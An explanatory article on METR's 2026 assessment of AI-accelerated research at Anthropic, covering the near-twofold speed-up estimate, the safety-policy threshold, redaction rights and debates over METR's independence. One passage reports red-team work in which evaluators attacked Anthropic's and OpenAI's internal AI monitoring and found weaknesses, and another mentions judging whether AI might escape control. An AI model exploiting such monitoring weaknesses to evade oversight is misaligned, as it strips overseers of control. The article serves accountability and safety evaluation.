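METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. It also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What Anthropic had told the public

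Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

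A difference of 0.03 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters here because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report overall understated the acceleration then under way.

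METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 in early November that it might imminently meet its threshold for acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company already had. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

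METR had reached a similar judgment in its earlier review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. METR published that objection in May, and by October it was describing something like that acceleration.

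METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but readers of the public report had not.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developer's intentions. One safeguard is to monitor what models do inside the company, and METR has tested such monitoring, which can't be done from outside. In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported a similar result at OpenAI.

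### The right to redact

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what it leaves out. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

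Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own view, and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. If METR had found out which techniques doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing them would have spread the acceleration METR was worried about. But the same rule also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody outside can tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

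The redactions most affected the evidence about what is causing the speed-up. Readers can see the AECI scores, argue about the slopes and redraw the chart, as dprkay did. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the claim that AI is responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to print. That may be so, but a reader who accepts it is trusting METR about both the conclusion and the strength of the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz would like Congress to demand the full report.

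Approval rights of this kind are normal. METR agreed to them with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and with OpenAI for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A closer arrangement began while the assessment was still running. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and explained that details such as compute and training stay private because they are commercially sensitive. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the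 company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore always publish its conclusion, though possibly without the full argument for it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is the wrong body to check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself.

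The point about authority is right, since METR had access in the autumn of 2026 only because Anthropic chose to grant it. The charge of closeness is harder to square with what METR published. In the same month that Anthropic planned to go public, METR said that the company's public report understated the acceleration and that the company may have crossed its own warning line months earlier. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that. Still, an outsider can't see what a friendlier or more hostile team would have concluded from the same redacted evidence.

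In September, before any of this came out, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of judging whether AI might escape control is too young for auditing, because companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra also argued that if expert judgments stay opaque, other researchers can't criticise the methods, and good standards never develop. The assessment of Anthropic fits that worry rather well, because although it is the most informative document of its kind, other researchers can reanalyse only the part that its conclusions depend on least.

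### What outsiders could have known

The assessment can be read as mostly confirming what was already public. In April, Anthropic's own figures, with a break at Opus 4.5, gave 1.9 times, the same as METR's main result seven months later. Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, inferred from other numbers Anthropic had published by mid-2026 that AI had plausibly more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised by how many people found the result surprising.

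But the people best placed to interpret the public record had not drawn that conclusion. Mowshowitz says that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The April figure also wasn't much use on its own, because it depended on one new model and became 4.3 with a different break. Nearly all the public evidence for a doubling came from Anthropic, whereas Epoch's index, which outsiders control, pointed to a figure closer to 1.4.

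Outsiders could therefore see the direction of the change faintly, and more clearly if they took a developer's word for it. Inside access gave only limited help in estimating its size. The unreleased models made a lasting change more credible than a single jump, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes both Greenblatt's forecast and a near tripling. Access mattered most for identifying the cause, because ruling out compute required Anthropic's compute records and judging the estimate of 80% requires the redacted material.

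All of this evidence is about Anthropic. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have accelerated more or less than Anthropic, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers together doesn't show how they differ. OpenAI has published some data on its own research. dprkay reads it as showing that the researchers who use AI most heavily, at the 90th percentile, doubled their daily token spending to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026. OpenAI chose this measure, and it tracks how much AI the researchers use. It doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

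The assessment also happened only once. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the six embedded evaluators measured the same things every few months, and Anthropic redacted the results in the same way each time, outsiders could at least follow how the results changed.
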